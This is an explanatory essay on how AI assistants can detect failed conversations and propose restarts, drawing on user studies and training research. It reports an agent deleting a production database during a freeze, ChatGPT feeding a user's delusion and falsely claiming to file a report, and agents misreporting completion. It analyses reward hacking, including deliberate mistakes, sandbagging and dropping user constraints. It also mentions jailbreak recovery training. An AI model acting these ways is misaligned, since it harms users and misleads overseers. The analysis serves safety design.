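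An agent has to tell the user about an irreversible action before taking it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent admitted what it had done, but by then the founder could no longer prevent the deletion.

After a rollback, the assistant should check that it worked. In the date example, it would rerun the tests to confirm that the second one passes again and the original one still fails. The assistant should also list any messages, payments or other outside actions that are still in effect. That list should come from the harness's log, because agents can be wrong about what they have done. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

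## How should an assistant propose a restart to the user?

Systems such as AgentRewind go back to an earlier state without the user's approval, while users of an ordinary chatbot have to notice that a conversation has gone wrong and restart it themselves. An assistant that proposes a restart notices the problem and lets the user decide what to do. The proposal is worth the interruption only if users often miss the problem, or notice it but don't think of restarting.

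### Can users notice for themselves?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website in April and May 2026. It defined friction as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, such as a vague request, a wrong answer or a round of clarification. Friction appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of it, nearly always by leaving something out of the request. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because of limits on what it could do or because it invented facts. In the other 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request, which is probably how many bad framings begin.

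Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half, they repaired the misunderstanding directly, for example by correcting the output or pasting in missing material. In 22.3%, they repeated or reworded the request. They restarted in only 0.8%, or about 1,000 conversations, and some of these users supplied a handoff document. The study counted only restarts within the same chat and couldn't detect users who opened a new one, so the true figure may be much higher.

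Friction counted as productive if it led to clarification, learning or better output. That happened in 61.8% of the conversations where users repaired the misunderstanding directly, and in 81.5% of those where they challenged the model's reasoning. Changing only the wording of a request was less successful, with 19.8% of those conversations ending unproductively. These are correlations, and a user who can challenge the model's reasoning may already be close to the answer. Still, they fit the earlier evidence that a new attempt needs new information.

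Claude labelled the conversations and the researchers received only totals, so they couldn't check the labels. In its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude's descriptions are interpretations and sometimes overstate problems. Anthropic supplied the data but could review the findings only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy (Anthropic, 2026).

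In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures that users gave no sign of noticing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labelled 63% as failures. Users gave no sign of noticing 79% of these failures and reacted openly to 12%. In the remaining 9%, they noticed some problems but missed others. In conversations with more than one user message, users gave no sign of noticing 50% of the failures.

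One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither of them notices. The "death spiral", in which the user keeps correcting the assistant and gets much the same output each time, was rare.

The 79% is probably too high as a measure of what users miss. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before reaching the goal. Some of those users must have seen the problem and left, perhaps to try again in a new chat. Both studies could therefore have missed many restarts that people already make by hand.

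Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as unnoticed, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

When debugging, users do notice that a test still fails, and the failures users openly noticed were most strongly associated with software development. But a user can't learn from a failing test that the assistant has never opened the carrier's data file. A user's silence doesn't mean approval either. In 81.5% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, users wrote blunt requests, meaning messages that don't acknowledge the assistant's output. Users also reworked the output less often on the highest-stakes tasks than on the tier below (52% against 60%), and more often just tried to understand it. Relying on users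 to detect problems may therefore work worst where mistakes are most serious.

### How people repair misunderstandings

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) analyses recordings of everyday talk. It distinguishes signalling a problem from fixing it, and finds that speakers usually do both themselves, often within the same sentence. A listener who notices a problem normally waits for the speaker to finish, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it.

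When a speaker makes a mistake, listeners tend to point to the problem and leave the correction to the speaker. In one recording, a boy counting aloud jumped from six to eleven, then said eight, nine and ten. The other children waited until he reached ten to ask "Eleven?", and he corrected himself. When listeners do offer a correction, they often phrase it as a guess, such as "You mean narrow?" A flat correction can come across as disagreement. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues found listeners signalling communication problems in all 12 languages they sampled, so the practice isn't limited to English (*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, 2015).

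How an assistant should propose a restart depends on who introduced the mistake. In the date example, the assistant guessed that time zones were the cause, so it should withdraw that guess without waiting for the user to object. If it doubts something the user supplied, such as the expected date in the test, it can ask "Is 4 March still right?" and leave the correction to the user.

Speakers can also correct a misunderstanding after the other person replies. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes this as a way to stop a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. It works only if the reply makes the misunderstanding visible. A programmer who reads the first patch will see that the assistant suspects time zones, but a user who only runs the tests may not. If the assistant writes "I'm assuming this is a time-zone bug", either user can object.

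An assistant can't rely on users to start repairing a misunderstanding as often as they would with a person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked to a conversational agent. They started repairs less often through a text interface than when a person spoke the agent's words, and even less often when they knew a machine had written them. In written discussion, people also often start repairs that nobody completes, according to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*. A restart proposal should therefore include everything the user needs to answer it, rather than begin a long exchange about what went wrong.

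### A good proposal and a bad one

Nobody appears to have compared different wordings of a restart proposal with real users. The work on repair, handoffs and rollback nevertheless suggests a message like this for the date example:

> My three patches haven't fixed the delivery-date test, which still expects 4 March and gets 3 March, and the first patch broke a second test. I assumed this was a time-zone bug but never confirmed it, and I haven't looked at the data the calculation reads. I suggest starting again in a new conversation. I'd keep the error, your instruction not to change the public functions, and a list of what I tried, and I'd remove my three patches. You haven't edited those files since, so you wouldn't lose any work, and you could still come back to this chat. You'd have a short summary to check, and I'd need to reread a few files. Would you like to restart, or should I stay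 in this conversation and check the data first?

The first paragraph gives evidence that something has gone wrong and names the assumption now in doubt. A user who knows that the carrier has changed its schedule could say so and make the restart unnecessary. The second paragraph explains what the assistant would keep and the downsides of restarting. The third offers a real choice, because continuing would also involve a change of approach. If the only alternative to restarting were a fourth time-zone patch, the user would have little reason to choose it.

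A bad proposal might look like this:

> I'm so sorry for the frustration! This conversation is quite long, and your original request was a little ambiguous. It would work best to open a new chat and describe your problem again in more detail. I've also reported this issue to our engineers.

This message gives no evidence and blames the wrong things, since the conversation is only a few messages long and the request was clear enough. It also leaves the user to work out what to carry over. The instruction about public functions could easily be lost, and so could the record of the failed patches, even though the patches would still be in the code. The message's last sentence is also false unless the product has a way to report problems to engineers.

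*On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* notes that ways of signalling trouble differ in how they assign responsibility for it. "Your request was ambiguous" blames the user, while "I assumed" takes responsibility for the guess. Sometimes the request did leave something out, as in much of the friction that Shao and colleagues studied. Even then, the user mainly needs to know which detail is missing, so the assistant can ask for it.

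Published guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI supports this approach, although the principles are general and not specific to restarts. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to own its mistakes without excessive self-criticism and to respect people's right to make their own decisions. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to point out briefly when a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, then to respect the user's decision.

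### Interruptions, lost work and refusals

A harness could avoid interrupting the user by restarting automatically. Whether asking gives better results depends on how well users can judge the proposals. Suppose a fraction π of the assistant's proposed restarts are good ones. A good restart raises the chance of success by G points and a false restart lowers it by L points. Restarting without asking gives an average gain of

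πG − (1 − π)L.

If the assistant asks first, users accept a share a of the good proposals and a share b of the false ones. Reading each proposal costs them the equivalent of r points. The average gain is then

πaG − (1 − π)bL − r.

With invented figures of π = 0.6, G = 30 and L = 20, restarting automatically gains 10 points. If users accept 80% of the good proposals but only 30% of the false ones, and r is 1, asking gains 11. If they accept 80% of both, asking gains 7. Asking therefore beats restarting automatically only when users can tell good proposals from false ones, so the message has to show the evidence that a restart is needed. No study has measured the acceptance rates a and b for restarts. Users may reasonably want to decide even when their decisions don't improve the average result, particularly if the restart would change their files.

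The assistant can reduce r by timing its proposal well. Agents fix many errors by themselves, so the assistant could wait to propose a restart until it would normally report back, unless it is about to do something irreversible. A proposal interrupts the user less when it comes with a report of a third failed test than when it comes while the user is doing something else.

When a conversation restarts, users can lose explanations they want to reread or a draft they half liked, as well as code. They may also have put more effort into important work, since the highest-stakes conversations in the Stanford study averaged 12.4 turns and the lowest-stakes ones 6.5. The assistant should keep the old conversation available and let the user check the handoff summary before relying on it.

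Some users will want to continue anyway. They may know something the assistant doesn't, or prefer one more attempt to reading a summary. The assistant should then continue, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence that its old diagnosis was right. In the date example, it could open the data file. It also shouldn't repeat the proposal after every failure. Unless new evidence appears, it could wait longer after each refusal before proposing a restart again, much as TokenEconomizer spaces out its checks.

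### Tools that leave the decision to users

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation, after long chats had produced strange and sometimes hostile replies. At the limit, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context. Microsoft later raised the limit. A cap like this doesn't require the system to detect that a conversation has gone wrong, but it ends good conversations along with bad ones. It also wouldn't have helped in the date example, where the assistant wrote three useless patches in fewer than five exchanges.

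Current tools mostly leave the user to decide whether to restart. In the table, the entries for chat products come from Barry and Hines, and those for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation.

| Tool | What the user does | What happens to the old messages |
|---|---|---|
| Message editing in ChatGPT and Claude | Rewrites any of their earlier messages | They stay in a separate branch |
| Message editing in Gemini and Duck.ai | Rewrites only their latest message | Everything before it stays in the context |
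| ContextBranch, a research system | Saves a checkpoint, explores in a branch and copies chosen messages back | They stay in their own branch |
| Barry and Hines's editable transcript | Describes a change, and a model rewrites the conversation | The rewritten version replaces them |
| Rewind in Claude Code | Returns to an earlier message, with or without the earlier files | Later messages leave the context |
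| New session in Claude Code | Clears the context and writes a new brief | They all leave the context |

Users of ChatGPT or Claude can already restart without losing anything by editing their first message. In the date example, the user could add "check the carrier's data before you blame time zones" to the original request. The model would then answer without its three failed patches in the context, and the old conversation would remain in the other branch. But the patches would still be in the user's code.

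Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, designed ContextBranch for planned detours, such as when a developer who has been improving a Python program wants to ask about rewriting part of it in Rust. They compared branched and ordinary conversations in 30 software scenarios with deliberately distracting detours. Branching improved overall answer quality by 2.5% and cut the context by 58.1%, from 31 messages to 13. The largest improvement was 13.2%, and the benefits came mainly in complex scenarios whose detours had little to do with the main task. The average gain is small, given that the detours were designed to distract. Branching also can't remove a misreading that happened before the checkpoint, because every branch started from there includes it.

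Barry and Hines tested editable transcripts with 17 people, 15 of whom worked in technology. Each person corrected an earlier detail, added a constraint and removed a digression in both an ordinary chat and an editable one. They reported less desire to start a new conversation when they could edit the old one. In sample conversations from these tasks, editing cut the average length from eight turns to four. But the instructions specified what to correct, so the study didn't test whether participants would have noticed the problems themselves. Rewriting the assistant's messages also removes the record of what it originally told the user, which may matter if the user has already acted on it.

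The user has to decide when to use any of these tools, and for most of them must also know which part of the conversation went wrong. An assistant could identify that part when it proposes a restart. If the user accepted, the product could open a new branch with the handoff summary at the top and keep the old branch for reference.

### When the user has come to share the mistake

An assistant that proposes a restart assumes that the user can judge whether the conversation has gone wrong. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a user, Allan Brooks, who could not do this for nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet.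 It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

An ordinary handoff summary could make such a conversation worse. Taking the goal only from the user's messages helps when only the assistant is mistaken, but here the user's messages would contain the delusion too, so the new conversation might begin with the goal of warning the authorities about the weaknesses. A blank restart would remove the claim from the context only until Brooks described it again, and a product that remembers earlier chats might restore it even if he didn't.

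The user might also have refused to restart. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might lead users to distorted beliefs, or to actions that conflict with their values. According to Anthropic's summary, users tended to rate such exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. Approval in the moment is therefore weak evidence that the conversation is going well, which is also a problem for training methods that reward approval.

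In a case like this, as well as proposing a restart, the assistant should stop endorsing the claim, whether or not the user agrees to restart, and explain what evidence would be needed to support it. The developer could also have a fresh model assess the claim without access to the conversation that produced it. Detecting the problem may be easier than making sure that someone acts on the warning, since Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

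Brooks got little help even after he realised what had happened. When he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him it had sent it for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. An assistant that has lost a user's trust can do further damage by promising help that doesn't exist. Even in a routine restart, the assistant should offer to save a summary or restore a file only if the product can do it.

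## How can a model be trained to recover and to restart?

An assistant has to see a reason for a restart before it can propose one. Prompting a model to review its own work was unreliable in early self-correction experiments, so researchers have trained models to correct wrong answers, to stop relying on their own earlier replies, and to rewind failed attempts. These methods suggest what a developer would have to reward to get good restart proposals, and what could go wrong.

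### Imitating corrections

The simplest idea is to collect examples of a model making a mistake and then correcting it, and to train the model to imitate them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. The model answered each problem, received an instruction saying there might be an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

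One set of training examples contained the model's own successful corrections. Another paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which a right answer stays right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed in response to these results. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
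|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Where imitation helped, it did so mainly by teaching the model not to change its answers. In the most extreme case, the model's second attempt never turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one.

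Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the mistakes in the examples came from the model before training, and the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is that a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it, without learning to correct anything.

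Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch, because every attempt comes from the model as it currently is. It doesn't by itself stop the model from settling into a habit of never changing its answer, so SCoRe has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then score higher only by making better second attempts. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, r_1 and r_2, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus of

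α(r_2 − r_1),

where α is a positive number, preferably above 1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns the bonus, and spoiling a right answer costs the same amount.

On maths, accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first answer to the second, compared with 2.2 points without the first stage of training and 2.6 without the bonus. On short programs, where the researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro, success rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between the two answers. The maths model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. Most of its improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Similarly, a model trained to restart conversations may benefit most from learning when a restart is unnecessary.

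### What ordinary training already teaches

Developers now often use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks that take many steps, and the agents may learn to recover from errors even when no one is aiming for it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models before and after such training. Both versions wrote the next action for 191 unfinished runs that contained a failed tool call. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the original in 27.2%.

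They found the same thing on programming tasks and in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. After a planted error, the trained model chose the better next action in about two-thirds of cases, but at ordinary moments in a run it did so less than half the time. On the programming tasks, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The model had apparently become better at recovering from mistakes without becoming better at avoiding them.

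Recovery takes extra turns, so this skill is worth less when turns are scarce, as when a user will put up with only two more patches. The researchers gave the trained model and the original eight tries each at every FrozenLake map and counted a map as solved if any try succeeded. With up to 70 turns per try, the trained model solved 72.4% of maps and the original solved 61.6%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 28.7%, slightly fewer than the original's 30.3%. When the researchers varied the limit during training and told the model what it was, success with a quarter of the turns rose to 37.6%, and success with all 70 did not fall.

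*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models would turn back in mazes. It placed them at 2,500 dead ends where they could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. The models had been trained first to imitate maze solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

| Average probability of turning back | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.4% |
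| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 16.9% |

These are large relative gains, but both models still usually failed to turn back. At 1,824 of the dead ends, Qwen3-8B gave the correct move no chance. In a related maths test, the researchers inserted an unrelated step into a solution, and all four models recovered more often after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

The same training made the models' attempts less varied. After reinforcement learning, 128 continuations sampled from the same point in a maths solution contained fewer distinct ideas. In the mazes, Qwen3-8B solved 13.0% after reinforcement learning and 7.6% after imitation alone. But when the software blocked illegal moves, the imitation-only version, whose routes were more varied, solved 62.6%, compared with 39.2% after reinforcement learning. Because fresh attempts need to differ, reinforcement learning could make a model better at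 recovering within a conversation while reducing what it gains from a blank restart.

### Answering as if the conversation were new

A developer could also try to make restarts unnecessary by training a model to answer late in a conversation as it would if all the information had come in a single message. Chen and colleagues, who measured contextual inertia, developed a method for this called RLSTA.

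RLSTA starts by choosing suitable conversations. For each one, the model answers several times from the full conversation and several times from a single message containing all the requirements. RLSTA keeps the conversation only if the model is right more often from the single message. This removes problems the model can't solve either way and conversations that didn't make it less accurate.

The model then practises writing the last reply. Each reply m earns R_v, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It also earns an anchor reward for being a likely reply to the complete task:

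R_s = [p(m_1) × p(m_2) × ... × p(m_n)]^(1/n).

Here p(m_t) is the probability that the original model would write token m_t next, given the single complete message and the reply so far. The power 1/n stops long replies from scoring low just for being long. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. A reply that carries on from an old mistake should score low, because nothing in the complete message leads to that mistake.

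The total reward is R_v + R_s/G, where G is the number of replies in a GRPO group. Dividing by G keeps the anchor from outweighing correctness. After the division, the anchor rewards across the group add up to less than 1. If k replies are correct, the group's average reward is below (k + 1)/G, which is at most 1 when at least one reply is wrong. Every correct reply gets a reward of at least 1, so in that case it is always above the average.

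The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, an open model that the researchers trained only on school maths. As in their tests of contextual inertia, the user either adds requirements one at a time or corrects wrong values.

| Training | Maths, requirements added | Code, requirements added | Maths, values corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| Imitating right answers | 82.6% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
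| GRPO, rewarding only right answers | 83.9% | 47.2% | 88.2% |
| RLSTA | 90.3% | 55.2% | 89.8% |

The gains carried over to code, which suggests the model learned something general about using a conversation. The anchor reward helped most when requirements arrived in pieces. When the user corrected wrong values, ordinary GRPO produced most of the gain, and it did slightly better than RLSTA for one of the four models tested. RLSTA did about as well without the reward for right answers, so it might work on tasks where no program can check the result.

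Another method, RLAAR, rewards a model for declining to answer until it has enough information. Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with RLAAR's published figures, measuring the share of the single-message score that a model keeps in conversation. The untrained model kept 54.6%, RLAAR 76.4% and RLSTA 74.4%. RLSTA did better on maths and tool calls, and RLAAR on database queries and code. Telling the RLSTA model to hold back early answers as well raised its figure to 77.3%, so the approaches seem to complement each other. CollabLLM, which trains a model to ask for more details, did no better than the untrained model on these tasks.

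Holding back works only if the assistant can tell that something is missing. In the date example, the request looks complete, so the assistant has good reason to start work and must be able to drop its diagnosis later. RLSTA trains this ability, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't teach a model to choose between answering, asking and declining. It also relies on the user to supply every fact. If the user never says that time zones are irrelevant, the model has no new information to act on.

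*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's earlier replies as well as its last one. The model writes each reply in an ordinary conversation that includes its own earlier messages. A slowly updated copy of the model then computes how likely each word of the reply would be without those earlier messages. For the last reply, the copy also reads a complete statement of the task. Training moves the model towards the copy's probabilities and doesn't require a program to check the answers.

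MAIGO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four kinds of task from 52.8% to 66.1% when requirements arrived in pieces, while RLSTA raised it to 57.6%. Without the training on earlier replies, MAIGO reached 61.6%. The comparison may be unfair to RLSTA, because every method got only 100 training steps and RLSTA gained far more on maths in its own study. Most of MAIGO's lead came from tool calls, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%. But in a separate test with slightly different scoring, deleting the assistant's earlier messages raised the untrained model's accuracy on the same kind of task from 16.8% to 54.5%. Removing old replies may therefore still work better than training a model to ignore them, at least on tool calls.

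### Learning to rewind

*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTRAIL, a method for training an agent to return to an earlier point in its task. It gives a small model, Qwen3-4B, a rewind tool much like AgentRewind's, for use in simulated environments. The agent decides when to go back and how far, and it keeps a short note on what it learned from the abandoned attempt. This is useful in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. Pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle impossible, but the agent can return to just before the push and note that the corner is a trap.

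Unlike AgentRewind, ReTRAIL trains the model to use the tool. It has two learning signals, one for the agent's actions and one for its notes.

Rewinding produces several attempts from an identical starting point, which makes them easy to compare. ReTRAIL groups the attempts that share both the state and the history before it, and scores each by

A = N_task(S) + λ N_state(G).

S is the agent's progress on the task when that attempt ended. G is the reward it collected from the shared state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. N is the scaling that GRPO applies within a group, which is every attempt at the task for S and only the attempts from the same state and history for G. The weight λ balances the two parts. If three attempts from one Sokoban position trap a box and a fourth doesn't, the fourth gets credit for the moves that avoided this.

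The reward for a note is the progress after the rewind minus the progress on the abandoned branch:

r_note = v_after − v_abandoned,

with both measured from the state the agent returned to. If the abandoned branch had put one box on a target and the new one puts three, the note earns 2. If both manage one, it earns nothing. The subtraction matters because some positions are easy, and a useless note written at an easy position would otherwise look good. When the researchers rewarded only the progress after the rewind, success with three attempts fell from 95.3% to 80.2% on the puzzle game MineSweeper and from 93.7% to 84.9% on Sokoban.

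The table gives ReTRAIL's success rates. In the middle column, the agent can rewind at any time, but an irreversible failure such as hitting a mine ends the attempt. In the last column, it can go back after such a failure, for up to three attempts in total. Every setting has a limit of 60 model calls.

| Task | No rewinding | Rewinding, one attempt | Rewinding, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
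| MineSweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

The rewind tool did little to help models without this training. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO lost between 0.5 and 3.0 points when they could rewind within one attempt. Scores for agents trained with LaMer, a method that teaches agents to learn from one full attempt to the next, changed by less than two points in either direction. The main exception was an untrained model prompted to reflect on its failures, which gained about four points on each of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, from a low base.

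The 95.3% should be read with care, because an agent that hits a mine learns exactly where it is and can go back and avoid it. The best other method reached only 70.8% with the same chances, so training clearly helped the agent use what it had learned. But few failures in ordinary work are so informative. A failed time-zone patch, for example, doesn't reveal that a data file is out of date. The 4.7-point gain from rewinding before hitting a mine is probably a better guide to how well the agent notices trouble for itself.

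Most of the benefit of extra attempts at MineSweeper depended on the notes. When the agent carried forward the raw record of the abandoned branch instead, its success rate with three attempts was only 69.7%. This is further evidence for carrying over a short summary rather than the old conversation.

ReTRAIL stops scoring an abandoned attempt at the rewind, so later progress counts towards the note and the new attempt but not towards the decision to go back. A reward for proposing restarts would have to score that decision directly.

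### Starting from the model's own failures

To practise recovering, a model has to start from something that has already gone wrong. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where these starting points should come from in safety training. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, can lead a reasoning model to start planning a harmful answer, and the model then often finishes that answer.

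Self-ReSET runs a second model that checks the first model's reasoning as it is written. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the system cuts it off and stores the unfinished text. The first model later has to continue from that text. It gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, also helpful. Otherwise it gets 0. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the starting points stay current as the model changes.

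The table shows how often three models gave safe answers to one set of jailbreak prompts. RECAP also trains a model to recover, but from a fixed set of unsafe openings.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
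| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, training with fixed openings did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, while training with the model's own failures gave a gain of 12 points. The advantage was smaller for one of the other models, and Self-ReSET was not always ahead on plainly worded harmful requests. Still, the result agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found for maths. Models learn to correct the mistakes they practise on, so they should practise on their own recent mistakes.

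Training for restarts could apply Self-ReSET's method to conversations. A developer would save conversations in which the current model went wrong and keep replacing them with newer ones. Self-ReSET also needs a failure detector, and a bad framing is much harder to detect than a harmful plan.

### From restarting alone to asking a person

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to abandon an unproductive line of thought and solve the problem again from the beginning. The share of answers containing a restart rose from 0.5% to over 30%, without any written examples to imitate. Training can therefore build on even a rare behavior. At a rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight answers contain at least one restart, which GRPO can reinforce when it succeeds.

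All of this happens inside a single answer, so no user has to agree to it, read a summary or lose any work. ReTRAIL's agent also rewinds without asking anyone. CollabLLM trains a model to ask the user for missing details, but no published work appears to train a model to tell a person that the conversation has gone wrong and propose starting again.

### A reward for proposing a restart

The reward below is a construction that combines ideas from these methods, and nobody has trained a model with it. It starts from one saved conversation, such as the date example after the third patch. The developer runs the conversation forward many times in two ways. In some runs, the assistant writes a handoff summary and restarts. In the others, it carries on. The reward for proposing a restart is

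R = P_restart − c − P_continue,

where each P is the share of runs that succeed and c is the cost to the user. A cost of 0.10 means that the user would accept a chance of success 10 points lower to avoid reading the proposal, checking the summary and waiting. Carrying on without a proposal earns 0. The figures in this table are invented.

| Conversation | Success after a restart | User's cost | Success after carrying on | Reward for proposing |
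|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has misread the bug | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| The assistant is making slow progress | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| The task is too hard either way | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The assistant shouldn't propose the restart in the second row, even though it is more likely to succeed than the one in the first. A reward based only on success after a restart would still encourage that proposal. Similarly, rewarding only the progress after a rewind made ReTRAIL's notes worse.

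Estimating the two success rates takes a lot of computation. Each conversation needs a simulated user and, for coding tasks, a fresh copy of the files. With eight runs of each kind, the first conversation in the table would get a negative reward about 11% of the time by chance, but such errors should largely average out over thousands of conversations.

GRPO could use this reward if the developer left out its usual division by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies in a group propose a restart, half carry on, and the developer scores each kind by its average result. The division would then give every proposal an advantage of +1, whether it was worth 0.25 or 0.01. If the model never proposes a restart, the developer could add a few written examples or prompt it to consider restarting. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest using such examples only to get started.

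The choice of training conversations matters as much as the formula. RLSTA's filter finds conversations in which the model does better with a complete statement of the task than with the conversation history, and many of these would be good candidates for a restart. But if training included only those, the model could score well by proposing a restart every time. Training also needs conversations that are going well and tasks that a restart wouldn't help.

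In training, the assistant should write the handoff summary using only the conversation. RLSTA and MAIGO both train with a complete task statement that the developers already have. A deployed assistant has no such statement, and giving it one in training would make restarts look better than they are.

### Can a model game the reward?

A model might learn to make mistakes so that it can earn a reward for recovering, and SCoRe's bonus could encourage this. With α = 2, two right answers earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The mistake earns more reward whenever α is above 1. Kumar and colleagues' results show no clear sign of this behaviour. After training, first answers improved on maths and got worse on code by about two problems in 164. The penalty for moving away from the original model probably helped discourage it, and a model can't count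 on correcting a mistake it makes on purpose.

The restart reward has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant damages a conversation, reducing its chance of success without a restart from 80% to 25%. A restart that succeeds 60% of the time now earns +0.25, although the user is worse off than before the damage. ReTRAIL suggests a partial solution by training only the words of the note on the note's reward, so the agent gets no credit for making the abandoned branch worse. Similarly, the restart reward should apply only to the message that proposes the restart. The developer could train the rest of the conversation on its final result minus a penalty for the burden on the user. By that measure, damaging the conversation and restarting earns 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, while doing the work properly earns 0.80.

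Rewarding only the final result may not be enough to maintain the quality of each step. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents no bonus for recovering, yet the quality of individual steps fell as the agents got better at fixing errors. Penalizing every extra turn, or varying the number of turns as they did, would make early mistakes reduce the reward more.

A model could also learn to propose restarts to avoid hard work. The formula discourages this when the task is equally hard after a restart, because the proposal is then penalized for the burden on the user. But a restart might make the task easier in ways the user doesn't want. For example, if a restart resets the limit on steps, restarted runs get more chances to succeed. Runs with and without a restart should therefore have the same total step limit.

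A more serious loophole is that the assistant can leave the instruction about public functions out of the summary. That makes the problem easier, and the failing test may well pass. The developer should judge both kinds of run against the user's original request. If a third of the successful restarts in the first row of the table had broken that instruction, counting them as failures would lower the restart success rate to 0.40 and the reward from +0.25 to +0.05.

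The model could also deliberately do poor work when it carries on, to make restarting look better. One safeguard is to reward runs that carry on when they succeed. Another is to estimate P_continue with a frozen copy of the model, which gains nothing from failing.

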